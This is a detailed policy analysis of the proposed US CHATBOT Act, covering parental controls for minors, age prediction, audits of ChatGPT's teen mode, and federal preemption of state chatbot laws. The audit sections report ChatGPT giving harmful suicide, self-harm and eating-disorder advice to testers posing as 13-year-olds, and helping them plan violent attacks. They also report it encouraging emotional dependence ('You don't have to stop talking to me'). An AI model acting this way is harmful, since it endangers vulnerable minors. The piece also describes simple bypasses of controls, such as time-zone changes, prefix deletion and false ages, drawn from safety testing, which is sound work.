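Even if zero is ruled out, the number of minutes remains unclear. An "option" most likely means one of the choices a company offers, so if the menu ran from 30 minutes to four hours a day, the default would be 30 minutes. This reading could discourage companies from offering short limits. Meta already lets parents limit an app to 15 minutes a day. If it offered that choice in its stand-alone AI app, 15 minutes would become the default for every known minor there, and the locked limit for every teen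 without a family account. Meta could double the default to 30 minutes by taking the 15-minute choice away from the parents who wanted it. If a company let parents pick any number of minutes on a slider, its default would be one minute.

A regulator could instead ask whether a company's default was reasonably protective. That would avoid the strangest results, but it isn't what "most protective" means. Until a court settled the question, cautious companies would set very short limits, while companies competing for teenagers' time would set long ones and defend them later.

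The bill addresses the same problem for memory by making the default the most protective of the company's preset levels. A preset that made the chatbot useless would not strike the balance the bill requires. The bill does not provide presets for time, and there is no obvious reason for the difference.

Congress could extend the presets to time limits, or write a number into the law, as California did. Two hours a day might be too much for an 11-year-old and too little for a 17-year-old using a study assistant to finish an essay. A specific number would still be better than the present wording, because parents and companies would know what the law required, and companies would have no reason to hide their strictest settings.

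### The large additions and the small ones

The consent rule for teenagers is the bill's largest addition. Casper reported that CCIA told the committee parents should remain the main influence on their children's online habits, using the tools they already have. That works only if parents know which accounts their children have, and the bill would require the company to initiate contact with parents.

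Locked defaults are nearly as important, because they would protect a teenager whose parent clicked "agree" and never thought about the chatbot again. The automatic teen modes provide this protection for sexual and violent content, but usually not for notifications or total time. The vague time limit weakens this part of the bill more than any other.

Transcript access would also be a large change, since none of the main services gives parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. It is not necessarily a good change, because it would reduce older teenagers' privacy.

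Federal enforcement matters most in states without chatbot laws. The FTC can already sue a company over its practices, but it has to show that they were unfair or deceptive. Under the bill it would only have to show, for example, that a company had left notifications on for a user it knew was 15. State attorneys general could make a similar case in federal court. This would strengthen deterrence, but the bill would help an injured family less than California's law does, because it doesn't provide for private lawsuits.

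Enforcement would also depend on proving what a company knew about its users' ages, and employees are often the best witnesses to that. Curtis's office lists whistleblower protections among the ideas from his SAFE KIDS Act that advanced in Markey's bill instead. The CHATBOT Act as introduced has no such protections, so it would not protect an engineer who reported that a company had ignored its own estimates that thousands of users were minors.

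The bill's rules on suicide, sexual content and advertising would change less. Twelve states already require a crisis protocol, and the largest companies refer suicidal users to helplines and filter sexual content for minors. Making these practices compulsory would still have some value, because companies could no longer choose to drop them. The parental alert is the most useful of these additions, but it would help only families with the right kind of account.

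The bill's memory control would be a moderate change. ChatGPT's parental settings let a parent turn memory off, while the bill would let a parent choose how much memory the chatbot could use and for how long.

### Would companies turn minors away?

The bill as introduced does not require companies to accept minors. A company that refused a teenager an account would not have to contact a parent, create a family account or provide a transcript. Anthropic already bars minors from Claude, and Character.AI has stopped offering them open-ended chat.

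The cost of compliance would give smaller companies a reason to follow. eWeek expects that vendors may need clearer documentation of how their systems detect signs of age, record consent, manage memory, restrict advertising and handle complaints. They would also have to check that consenting adults were parents and keep conversation records secure. A start-up with a few thousand teenage users might reasonably decide that serving them was not worth the extra work.

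OpenAI, Google and Meta are much less likely to stop serving teenagers. They have already built age estimation and some parental controls, and about six in ten American teenagers used ChatGPT in 2025. Those teenagers are also future adult customers. OpenAI and Meta already officially exclude children under 13, and a duty to build family accounts would give them little reason to change that policy. Google might be the only large company to offer family accounts to children under 13.

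Large general-purpose assistants would therefore most likely keep their teenage users, with a parent's consent, while many companion apps would become adults-only. Senators who want to ban companions for minors might welcome that. Ambrose, who wants safeguards that don't cut children off from beneficial tools, would presumably be disappointed if small language-practice or writing apps also stopped serving minors.

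However, a company that barred minors would still be subject to the bill and would have to look for minors who got past its age limit. A 15-year-old who lied about his birth date, for example, could reveal his age in conversation. The company would then have an account that no parent had approved and that had none of the settings the law required.

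## Do parental controls protect minors

A family account doesn't protect a child whose parent never opens one, and it offers little protection to a child who can bypass it in a minute. Studies of chatbots rarely measure how often either happens, so the best evidence on uptake comes from social media, where parents have had similar tools for longer. Much of the evidence on how chatbots treat teenagers comes from adults posing as teenagers.

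### How many parents turn controls on

Few parents use the supervision tools in some social media apps. Discord told the Senate in March 2024 that 15,500 children's accounts were connected to a parent, The Hill reported. Discord had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone, so the share was below 0.6%. The share on Snapchat was also under 1%, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The paper reports that fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts were supervised at the end of 2022.

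The number of supervised teenagers on Instagram has since grown. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) announced a doubling, but if the share supervised had still been 10% in 2025, a doubling like that would have left about four teenagers in five unsupervised. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for ChatGPT, but its controls also depend on linked accounts, so there is little reason to expect much higher uptake.

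Controls on the device itself are far more common. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in March and April. Among families with smartphones, 49% had parental controls on the phone and 68% had at least one household rule about using it. FOSI's *Connected and Protected*, a survey of 1,000 American children and 1,000 of their parents in early 2025, also found that about half of parents used formal controls.

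A parent can set up a phone once, but teenagers use about 40 apps on average, according to research that the California paper cites. The difference in uptake is a good argument for recording a child's age on the device, as Ambrose proposes, instead of asking parents to set up each app separately.

Some parents don't supervise their teenager's chatbot use because they don't know about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about three in ten parents were unsure whether their teenager used chatbots, and another 18% believed their teenager did not. The CHATBOT Act's consent rule would reach these parents, but how many would then open a family account is unknown.

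Teenagers are even less likely to turn on limits for themselves. At Meta's trial in California in August 2026, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko testified about Take a Break, an optional Instagram reminder. Only 0.18% of teenage users had activated it in the first half of 2022, according to Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026).

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted that few teenagers had used a feature meant to counter addiction before Instagram turned it on by default, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Instagram chief testifies at Meta trial, says few teens used safety feature* (2026). NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reported that he wished the company had fixed the feature sooner.

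This is the clearest evidence for compulsory defaults over optional tools, because defaults reach families who would never have opened the settings menu. It does not show that every default works. Novaknown reports that Instagram now shows teenagers a notice after 60 minutes, but they can dismiss it. Teenagers could not dismiss the CHATBOT Act's time limit, so Instagram's notice is little evidence of how that limit would affect them.

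### How teenagers get round them

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* is the most detailed test of a chatbot's protections for teenagers. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between 13 July and 28 September 2026, roughly half before OpenAI launched its new teen mode on 18 August and half after. They registered most accounts as belonging to users aged 13 to 17 and linked some of them to a parent's account.

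Two of the controls that parents can schedule were easy to evade. Quiet hours shut the app, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the device's time zone. Study Hours, which are supposed to start new chats in the tutoring mode, work by placing "@study" in front of each message. When testers deleted the prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it.

OpenAI's homework reminders were no more effective. In 80 test runs with the tutoring mode off, a reminder appeared 91% of the time, and ChatGPT did the homework in every run. Before the launch, it had done so about 80% of the time. OpenAI says it gives teenagers the choice out of respect for their agency, which is reasonable for a 17-year-old but does little to help a parent who thought Study Hours were compulsory.

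The break reminders can also miss heavy use, because they seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teenager spends on the app. Common Sense Media saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. California's SB 243 could leave the same gap because it requires reminders only during a "continuing" conversation. The CHATBOT Act's time limit should avoid this problem because it applies to total use of the chatbot.

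The parental settings apply only to the account linked to a parent, so a teenager can avoid all of them by using a second, unlinked account or by not signing in. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* calls using an unlinked account the simplest loophole. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, written for FOSI, reached a similar conclusion after tests with a simulated teen account in November 2025. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) rightly cautions that those tests do not show how the current product performs.

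An adult birth date may also defeat the automatic protections. Common Sense Media registered several accounts with an age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. The testers wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode or asked for proof of age.

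A 15-year-old could sign up with OpenAI a month after the CHATBOT Act takes effect, give an adult birth date, and then mention being in ninth grade. That would probably meet the act's standard for knowing that a user is a minor, but it is unclear what OpenAI would then have to do. Neither the consent rule nor the duty to close existing accounts in the U.S. Senate text clearly covers this case. The settings for teens without a family account should still lock, but Congress would need to add a sentence if it wants the company to contact a parent at that point.

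All these tests show what a determined teenager could do, but no published study of chatbots seems to have measured how many teenagers do it. A parent whose 13-year-old isn't especially secretive may get more from the controls than the audits suggest.

### How often age prediction is wrong

Protections that apply only to minors also depend on identifying which users are minors. A Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 made one error rate for ChatGPT public. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, at a time when roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would get the version meant for adults.

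The system caught none of the accounts in the Common Sense test, which looks much worse, but the two results may be compatible. OpenAI uses the age of an account as one of its signals, and the test accounts had only a week of history. A handful of accounts is also too few to estimate an error rate. The test does suggest that a new account with a false age can go uncorrected for at least a week, even when its user is not trying to hide.

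Age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system put in teen mode, some of whom objected to proving their age. Their accounts stay open, and OpenAI sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of adults it misclassifies, and even a small share can mean a large number of people.

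Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and its age-prediction system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| Invented example | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All users | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone it flags. If only 5% of users were minors, the same system would flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so most of those flagged would be adults. The company could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but it would then miss more minors.

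The example also shows why the bill's knowledge standard is hard to apply. If two in three flagged users are minors, a reasonable person might think it likely that a particular flagged user is a minor without being sure. The bill as introduced sets no probability at which the company's suspicion counts as knowledge.

Age errors weaken compulsory defaults as much as they weaken parental controls. A locked time limit does not protect the 10,000 minors whom the system misclassifies as adults, and neither would a ban on companion chatbots for minors, unless it required stronger proof of age. Only safeguards that cover every user, such as SB 243's suicide protocol, avoid this problem.

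### What ChatGPT tells a teenager in distress

The quality of a chatbot's replies matters most when a teenager is at risk and no parent is watching. In its *Fake Friend* investigation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as 13-year-olds and received harmful responses from ChatGPT in 53% of 1,200 conversations, including advice about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A second CCDH investigation found that leading chatbots helped simulated 13-year-olds plan violent attacks.

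ChatGPT did better on this point in Common Sense Media's more recent tests. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused all explicit sexual role-play. The two groups used different prompts and scoring, so the change may be smaller than it looks. ChatGPT's main failure in the newer tests was that it often did not direct teenagers to sources of help.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts they had registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The table gives the share of replies to those 201 prompts that contained each kind of help.

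| Content of the reply | Before the teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The averages hide big differences between subjects. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that the experts judged did not need one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

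The new mode didn't necessarily cause the decline. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that its tests cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of the new mode. It also did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. Common Sense Media is also an advocate. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. Its clinical reviewers nevertheless found much of the advice sound, and for eating disorders they described refusals and referrals that parents would probably welcome.

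Even so, more than one in four replies that should have contained a resource did not, and parents could not have fixed that. None of the controls in the CHATBOT Act would change what ChatGPT tells a teenager about depression. The duty the committee added, to direct suicidal minors to crisis resources, would come much closer to doing so. An audit like this one could also help the FTC judge whether a company's efforts were reasonable.

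Emotional dependence is a similar problem, since a parent could shorten a conversation but only OpenAI can change ChatGPT's replies. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch, and most of the replies barely changed. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me," despite OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence.

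### Whether parents get the alerts

Safety alerts are meant to reach parents when a chatbot's reply isn't enough. In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm and found that OpenAI took at least 24 hours, and sometimes more than 48, to warn the parent. Sometimes OpenAI sent no warning, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

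In 2026, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. They received no alerts. OpenAI later told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Only some of the test accounts were newer than that, so the delay doesn't fully explain the result.

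Two accounts with much longer histories did produce alerts:

- Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that warranted a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.
- After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that warranted a crisis resource. They again received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject.

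The later alerts were therefore faster but still rare. They did not give the time of the conversation, and no further alert followed when the testers kept raising the same subjects.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on weeks of history than on how serious a message is. That would be a major flaw, because a teenager who has only asked about homework might disclose a crisis without triggering an alert. But the conclusion rests on four alerts, and the linking delay complicates the comparison with new accounts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert and how often it sends one.

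The tests also show, perhaps unintentionally, that even a perfect alert system could endanger some teenagers. One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, was scripted to warn that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the absence of an alert as a failure, which it would be for most families, but a message to this girl's father might have been the most dangerous response available. Allowing alerts to go to another trusted adult would reduce this risk, although the company would have to know who that adult was before the crisis.

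No comparable test of Meta's suicide alerts has appeared, but the California paper cites an earlier study of Meta's other safety tools for teenagers, which found that 64% were ineffective and only 17% worked as described. That study covered social media, and Meta's AI alerts may work better because a person reviews each case.

### Whether supervision changes what happens to teenagers

A parental control can work as its maker describes and still make no difference to a child's wellbeing. The most relevant evidence comes from Meta's Project MYST, a joint study with the University of Chicago that surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents about social media. The researchers found no association between parental supervision and teenagers' "attentiveness or capability" in managing their use, The American Bazaar reported. This was true whether parents or teenagers described the supervision, which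 included household rules as well as technical controls.

Research discussed in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction found that teenagers who had lived through stressful events were less able to regulate their social media use, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). Parental supervision may therefore be least helpful to the children under the most strain, which is a problem for any policy that relies on parents.

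The study does not prove that controls are useless, because parents may supervise the children who already have the most trouble. If controls reduced those children's problems to the average level, a survey would find no association even though the controls worked. The researchers also measured compulsive use, not exposure to sexual content or advice about suicide. A filter could reduce that exposure without making a teenager's use less compulsive. Limits may also work differently on a chatbot that replies personally to a teenager than on a feed of videos.

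Better studies are scarce. A literature review quoted in the California State Assembly paper found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after their parents started using controls, and none that tested controls against the harms that had led parents to use them.

In FOSI's 2026 survey, 81% to 86% of parents and children with controls on a device thought they worked, depending on the control. But parents who found a control useless have probably switched it off, which would raise the approval rate among those still using it. TikTok and a Disney grant programme funded the survey, and FOSI's members include Apple, Google and Amazon, all of which have an interest in parental tools.

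Conversations with parents may matter more than software, though here too the evidence is about attitudes. Nine in ten children told FOSI that they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. But Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten children had never had a parent or guardian talk with them about AI safety.

No study appears to have tested whether reading a teenager's chatbot transcripts leads to more of these conversations or discourages the teenager from confiding in anyone. So the benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy is still unmeasured.

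### What Australia's ban suggests

If parents struggle to supervise accounts, a government can try to remove the accounts instead. Australia has barred children under 16 from the main social media platforms since December 2025. FOSI's *Australia social media ban* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 children and parents before the ban and about 2,000 after it. Half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts.

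Families were still fairly positive about the ban. According to Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia’s social media age minimum*, 62% of parents and 58% of children said it had improved young people's mental health. Before it began, 42% of parents and 33% of children had expected that. Screen time fell, and the share of children worried about losing connection and support dropped from 56% to 39%.

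These answers are encouraging, but they reflect people's beliefs rather than a measured change in depression or self-harm. The sample also included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. The most useful lesson for the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, is that a ban can reduce use while leaving many children on the service. Children who stay by giving a false age may then have fewer protections than before, because the company thinks they are adults.

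The comparison is least helpful on what children would lose. A teenager shut out of Instagram loses contact with friends, but a companion app may have been replacing friends or may have been a way to practise talking to them. Australian surveys about social media cannot distinguish these cases.

### What the bill's two studies could settle

The Government Accountability Office could measure the uptake of family accounts almost completely, because companies would have exact counts. But section 11 of the U.S. Senate text does not require companies to share those counts, an omission that would be easy to correct.

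The office would find it much harder to judge how well each control works. The law would take effect everywhere on the same day, leaving no unaffected group of American teenagers to compare against. Parents who opened family accounts would also differ from those who didn't. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, since the rules stop at 18. Congress could also ask companies to record teenagers' use before the law took effect, or to randomly assign teenagers one of several reasonable default time limits and compare the results. The bill as introduced requires none of these steps.

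It would also be hard to count the teenagers who get around the controls. A company can count attempts to change a locked setting, but not the second accounts and false ages that it fails to detect. An anonymous survey of teenagers would probably reveal more about evasion than any company's records. The groups that the bill requires the office to consult include companies, parents, academics and child-safety advocates, but not teenagers.

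The National Science Foundation's study of minors' relationships and social needs would not examine parental controls. But the bill allows experiments where they are feasible and ethical, so researchers might compare teenagers who use a chatbot with and without unprompted messages. A clear result would help Congress decide which features to restrict. If a feature harmed most teenagers who used it, there would be little reason to let parents switch it back on.

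Neither study is likely to show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Deaths are too rare for an ordinary survey to detect a difference, and nobody could ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that might make things worse. Researchers would need to examine conversations from real cases, and companies, families and courts hold most of those.

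## Would the bill override state law, and how it fits Cruz's wider push

As introduced, the CHATBOT Act would leave most state chatbot laws in force, overriding them only where they conflict with it. States could still give children more protection. But the bill's safeguards for state laws are weaker for laws protecting teenagers than for those protecting younger children. A different Act of Congress could also still override state laws, and Cruz has been trying since 2025 to limit what states may do about AI.

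### What section 9 protects

Section 9 of the U.S. Senate text begins with conflict preemption, under which the Act would override a related state law "only to the extent" that the law conflicts with one of the Act's provisions. If one paragraph of a state statute conflicted, the rest would stay in force. Under the same section, nothing in the Act prohibits a state from enacting a law that "provides greater protection to children". The Act would also leave COPPA and student privacy laws unchanged.

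Courts recognise two kinds of conflict between state and federal law. In the first, a company cannot obey both laws because one requires what the other forbids. In the second, it can obey both, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. The second kind is much more open to dispute, because a judge has to decide what Congress's purpose was. Companies would certainly argue that state laws conflict in this second way, but a state could reply that section 9 covers only conflict with "a provision of this Act", not with the Act's general aims.

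The main weakness in the bill's express protection for stricter state laws is the word "children". Section 2 defines a child as someone under 13 and a teen as someone aged 13 to 17, and the bill repeatedly uses "child or teen" to cover both. Courts normally give a defined word its defined meaning and assume that Congress had a reason for leaving out a word it used elsewhere. On that reading, the protection ends at a user's 13th birthday, as COPPA's consent rule does.

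The omission may be an accident, since the bill's full title mentions only children even though most of its consent rules concern teenagers. Courts have also traditionally hesitated to override state safety laws without a clear instruction from Congress. A judge could therefore read "children" in its everyday sense, but a state would be unwise to rely on that reading.

A stricter state rule for teenagers would lack this express protection, but under the general test it would survive unless it conflicted with the Act. State rules for teens are therefore less safe from being overridden than rules for younger children, but most would still be fairly safe.

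Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act shows how Congress could write the clause better. His substitute for the August markup, published by the U.S. Senate, preserves any state law "at least as protective of users of AI chatbots" as the federal one. That covers users of every age. It also covers the "enactment or enforcement" of state laws, whereas section 9 of the CHATBOT Act mentions only enactment. A company might argue that section 9 therefore protects future state laws but not existing ones. That argument is weak, because displacing a law that the state could pass again the next day would make little sense, but adding "or enforcement" to section 9 would rule it out.

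### How particular state rules would fare

The CHATBOT Act appears to leave SB 243's right to sue intact. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the Act, but nothing in it bars states from letting families sue under state law. A company can send Californian teenagers the break reminders SB 243 requires and still obey every federal rule, so a lawsuit over missing reminders would not conflict with those rules.

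A company might still argue that Congress wanted only public officials to enforce rules on chatbots and minors. Google made a similar argument about COPPA in *Jones v. Google*, a case about children's data on YouTube. COPPA also lacks a private right of action, and it displaces state liability that is "inconsistent" with it. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that families could sue under state laws that forbade the same conduct as COPPA. The cases differ because SB 243 imposes some duties that the CHATBOT Act does not, but a state can add duties without contradicting the Act.

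State prosecutors would also keep their powers under state law. The bill limits state suits while an FTC case is pending, but only those brought under the federal Act, so California's attorney general could still sue the same company under California law.

Ordinary claims for negligence or wrongful death, such as those in the *Garcia* and *Raine* lawsuits, would probably survive as well, although Section 9 does not specifically mention them. The Act does not make compliance a defence to such claims, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a clause displacing a state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not bar them. A company could still tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules, which might help it show that it had taken reasonable care.

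It is harder to tell whether the bill would override a state ban on companion chatbots for teenagers. Minnesota legislators proposed a ban in 2025 that would have stopped companion services from admitting minors for "recreational purposes", and Connecticut's law comes close to a ban. The simpler kind of conflict, where a company cannot obey both laws, would not arise, because the CHATBOT Act never requires a company to accept teenagers and the company could comply with both by turning them away.

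The company would then argue that a state ban defeats the bill's purpose, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as putting "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". It would say that Congress wanted parents to decide whether a 15-year-old may use a companion chatbot, and that a state ban takes that decision away from them.

Two Supreme Court cases about car safety show how a court might approach this. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints because they wanted a mix of devices in use. The Court ruled that an injured driver could not sue under state law over the lack of an airbag. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), carmakers could also choose between two kinds of seat belt for certain rear seats. But giving them that choice was not an important aim of the federal rule, so the Court allowed a family to sue over the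 weaker belt.

Parental choice is clearly an important aim of the CHATBOT Act, which makes *Geier* the more worrying precedent for a state. However, the bill guarantees parents a choice only if a company decides to serve teenagers. Anthropic could continue to exclude all minors from Claude, whatever their parents wanted. Because any company may deny parents this choice, the bill is a weak basis for stopping a state from denying it too. A state ban would more likely than not survive, but settling the question in court might take years.

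For children under 13, the state could also rely on the "greater protection" clause. A company might argue that losing a supervised study assistant doesn't protect a child, but that would be much harder to argue about a romantic companion.

New York's restriction on memory would produce the same split by age. A company could offer parents the memory settings that the CHATBOT Act requires but keep the information New York protects out of all of them. If the company still challenged the restriction, New York could cite the "greater protection" clause for a 12-year-old, but for a 13-year-old it would have to argue that the two laws don't conflict.

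State age-check requirements would probably remain in force, because section 7 limits only what the FTC can require under the federal law. It does not stop Colorado, California or New York from requiring more under their own laws.

The federal bill would conflict with a state law that gave teenagers more privacy from their parents. Suppose a state barred chatbot companies from showing parents a 16-year-old's conversations about sexuality or abuse. The bill would require the company to give a parent with a family account the full record. The company could not obey both laws, and the federal law would override the state rule.

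| State rule | Child under 13 | Teen aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243's right to sue | Survives | Survives |
| California's two-hour daily default | Survives | Survives |
| New York's memory restriction | Survives | Probably survives, but open to challenge |
| Ban on companion chatbots | Very probably survives | Probably survives, but open to challenge |
| Ban on showing parents some conversations (invented example) | Unclear | Displaced |

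Under section 9, states could add to the restrictions on companies, but they could not relax the access that the bill gives parents. Calling the section a federal floor could therefore mislead anyone who thinks a full transcript gives the parent of a 16-year-old too much access.

### Whether the committee changed the clause

The official statements about the August committee vote do not mention state law. Sen. Curtis's office lists four provisions that the CHATBOT Act took from the SAFE KIDS Act, and none concerns preemption. The contents of the two Kim amendments are unclear, so they could have changed section 9.

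Some indirect evidence suggests that the committee did not add broad preemption. On the day of the vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Cruz and Cantwell about the bills before them. In its letter, *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), the Chamber asked that legislation on online privacy and content create "a single national standard" and prevent a patchwork of laws. It would have had less reason to ask if the bills already did so, but the letter covered all the bills together, and the Chamber may not have seen the final amendments.

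Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, also remained on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters after the vote. The group is unlikely to have knowingly endorsed a bill that displaced those laws. None of this shows whether the committee changed "children" to "children or teens", which would be the most useful small amendment to the clause.

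### The moratorium that failed

The CHATBOT Act's clause on state law is more modest than most of what Cruz has supported on state AI law. He argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, and Cruz took charge of the moratorium in the Senate. Budget rules limited what the bill could contain, so he tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

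To win the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children online and musicians from AI imitations, Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The exemption named child online safety but covered only "a generally applicable law or regulation" that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A general ban on deceiving consumers might have qualified, but SB 243, which California passed later that year, would have had difficulty qualifying because it applies only to chatbots.

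Maria Cantwell made this objection at the time in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She argued that laws requiring a chatbot to disclose that it was not human would not be exempt, because they were directed only at AI. She also warned that the moratorium would block bills on children and chatbots in three states: the Minnesota proposal, a North Carolina bill that would have made chatbot companies owe their users a "duty of loyalty", and a New York bill that would have required suicide hotline information.

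Cantwell overstated it when she said the amendment did "nothing to protect kids", since it would have preserved some general laws that protect them. But she was right about companion chatbot laws, which matter most here. Twelve states now have such laws, and most of these might have been unenforceable if the moratorium had passed and the states had accepted its terms.

Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She said that Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Some senators who voted for the amendment, including Cruz, still wanted preemption but had given up on that version, so opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote implies.

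### From the SANDBOX Act to the White House framework

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations that hindered their products. Companies could renew the two-year waivers for a total of up to ten years. The bill would not displace state law, so it fits his push for lighter regulation more than his push for preemption. But he released it with a policy framework that called for preventing a patchwork of state AI rules, and he said that month that the moratorium was not dead.

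President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Cruz attended the signing. The order also told White House advisers to draft a national AI law that would displace conflicting state laws, but it excluded child safety from that proposal. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says this exclusion left room for state chatbot laws while the threat of preemption discouraged other state efforts on AI.

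The exclusion applied to what the advisers would propose and did not bind Congress. The order also did not define which laws counted as child safety laws. SB 243's suicide protocol, for example, protects both adults and minors, so a federal law with the same exclusion might preserve it for a 16-year-old but not for a 19-year-old.

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, and to give parents tools to manage their children's accounts, screen time and privacy. It also asked Congress to let states enforce their *generally applicable* laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. This limit raises the same problem Cantwell had found in the 2025 amendment, because a law written specifically for chatbots is not generally applicable.

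The CHATBOT Act came less than six weeks after the framework, which Cruz did not write, and would carry out much of the framework's request for parental tools. Unlike the framework, the bill would override state laws only if they conflict with it.

### The bills of 2026

The next proposal was not Cruz's. On 4 June 2026 six House members, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft as a bipartisan attempt to codify existing federal AI programmes and set national rules.

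According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, not laws on their use or deployment, and would do so for three years. Trahan's office gave as an example California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models.

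Most chatbot laws concern how a company offers its product, so they should count as permitted. For example, a duty to refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line or to switch off notifications regulates deployment. Other rules are harder to classify. If New York forbids a chatbot to flatter a minor, a company may have to train its model differently, and it could argue that the state was regulating development. A better draft would say that states may regulate how a chatbot behaves towards minors, even if the company has to change its model to comply.

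Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state AI law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told Roll Call that states had already done far more on child safety than the draft would. Part of their complaint is that the draft offers states little in exchange for the powers they would lose.

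The KIDS Act, which the House passed later that month, moved in the opposite direction during negotiations. MLex's *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption knowledge* reported that House Republicans appeared to have made substantive concessions on state law. That fits Frank Pallone's defence of the final version as a minimum that states could exceed. Cruz did not write that bill either, but he would have a large say in its future because he planned to negotiate with the House after the Senate voted. If the two chambers combined their bills, they would have to choose one clause on state law for the whole package or keep a separate clause for each part.

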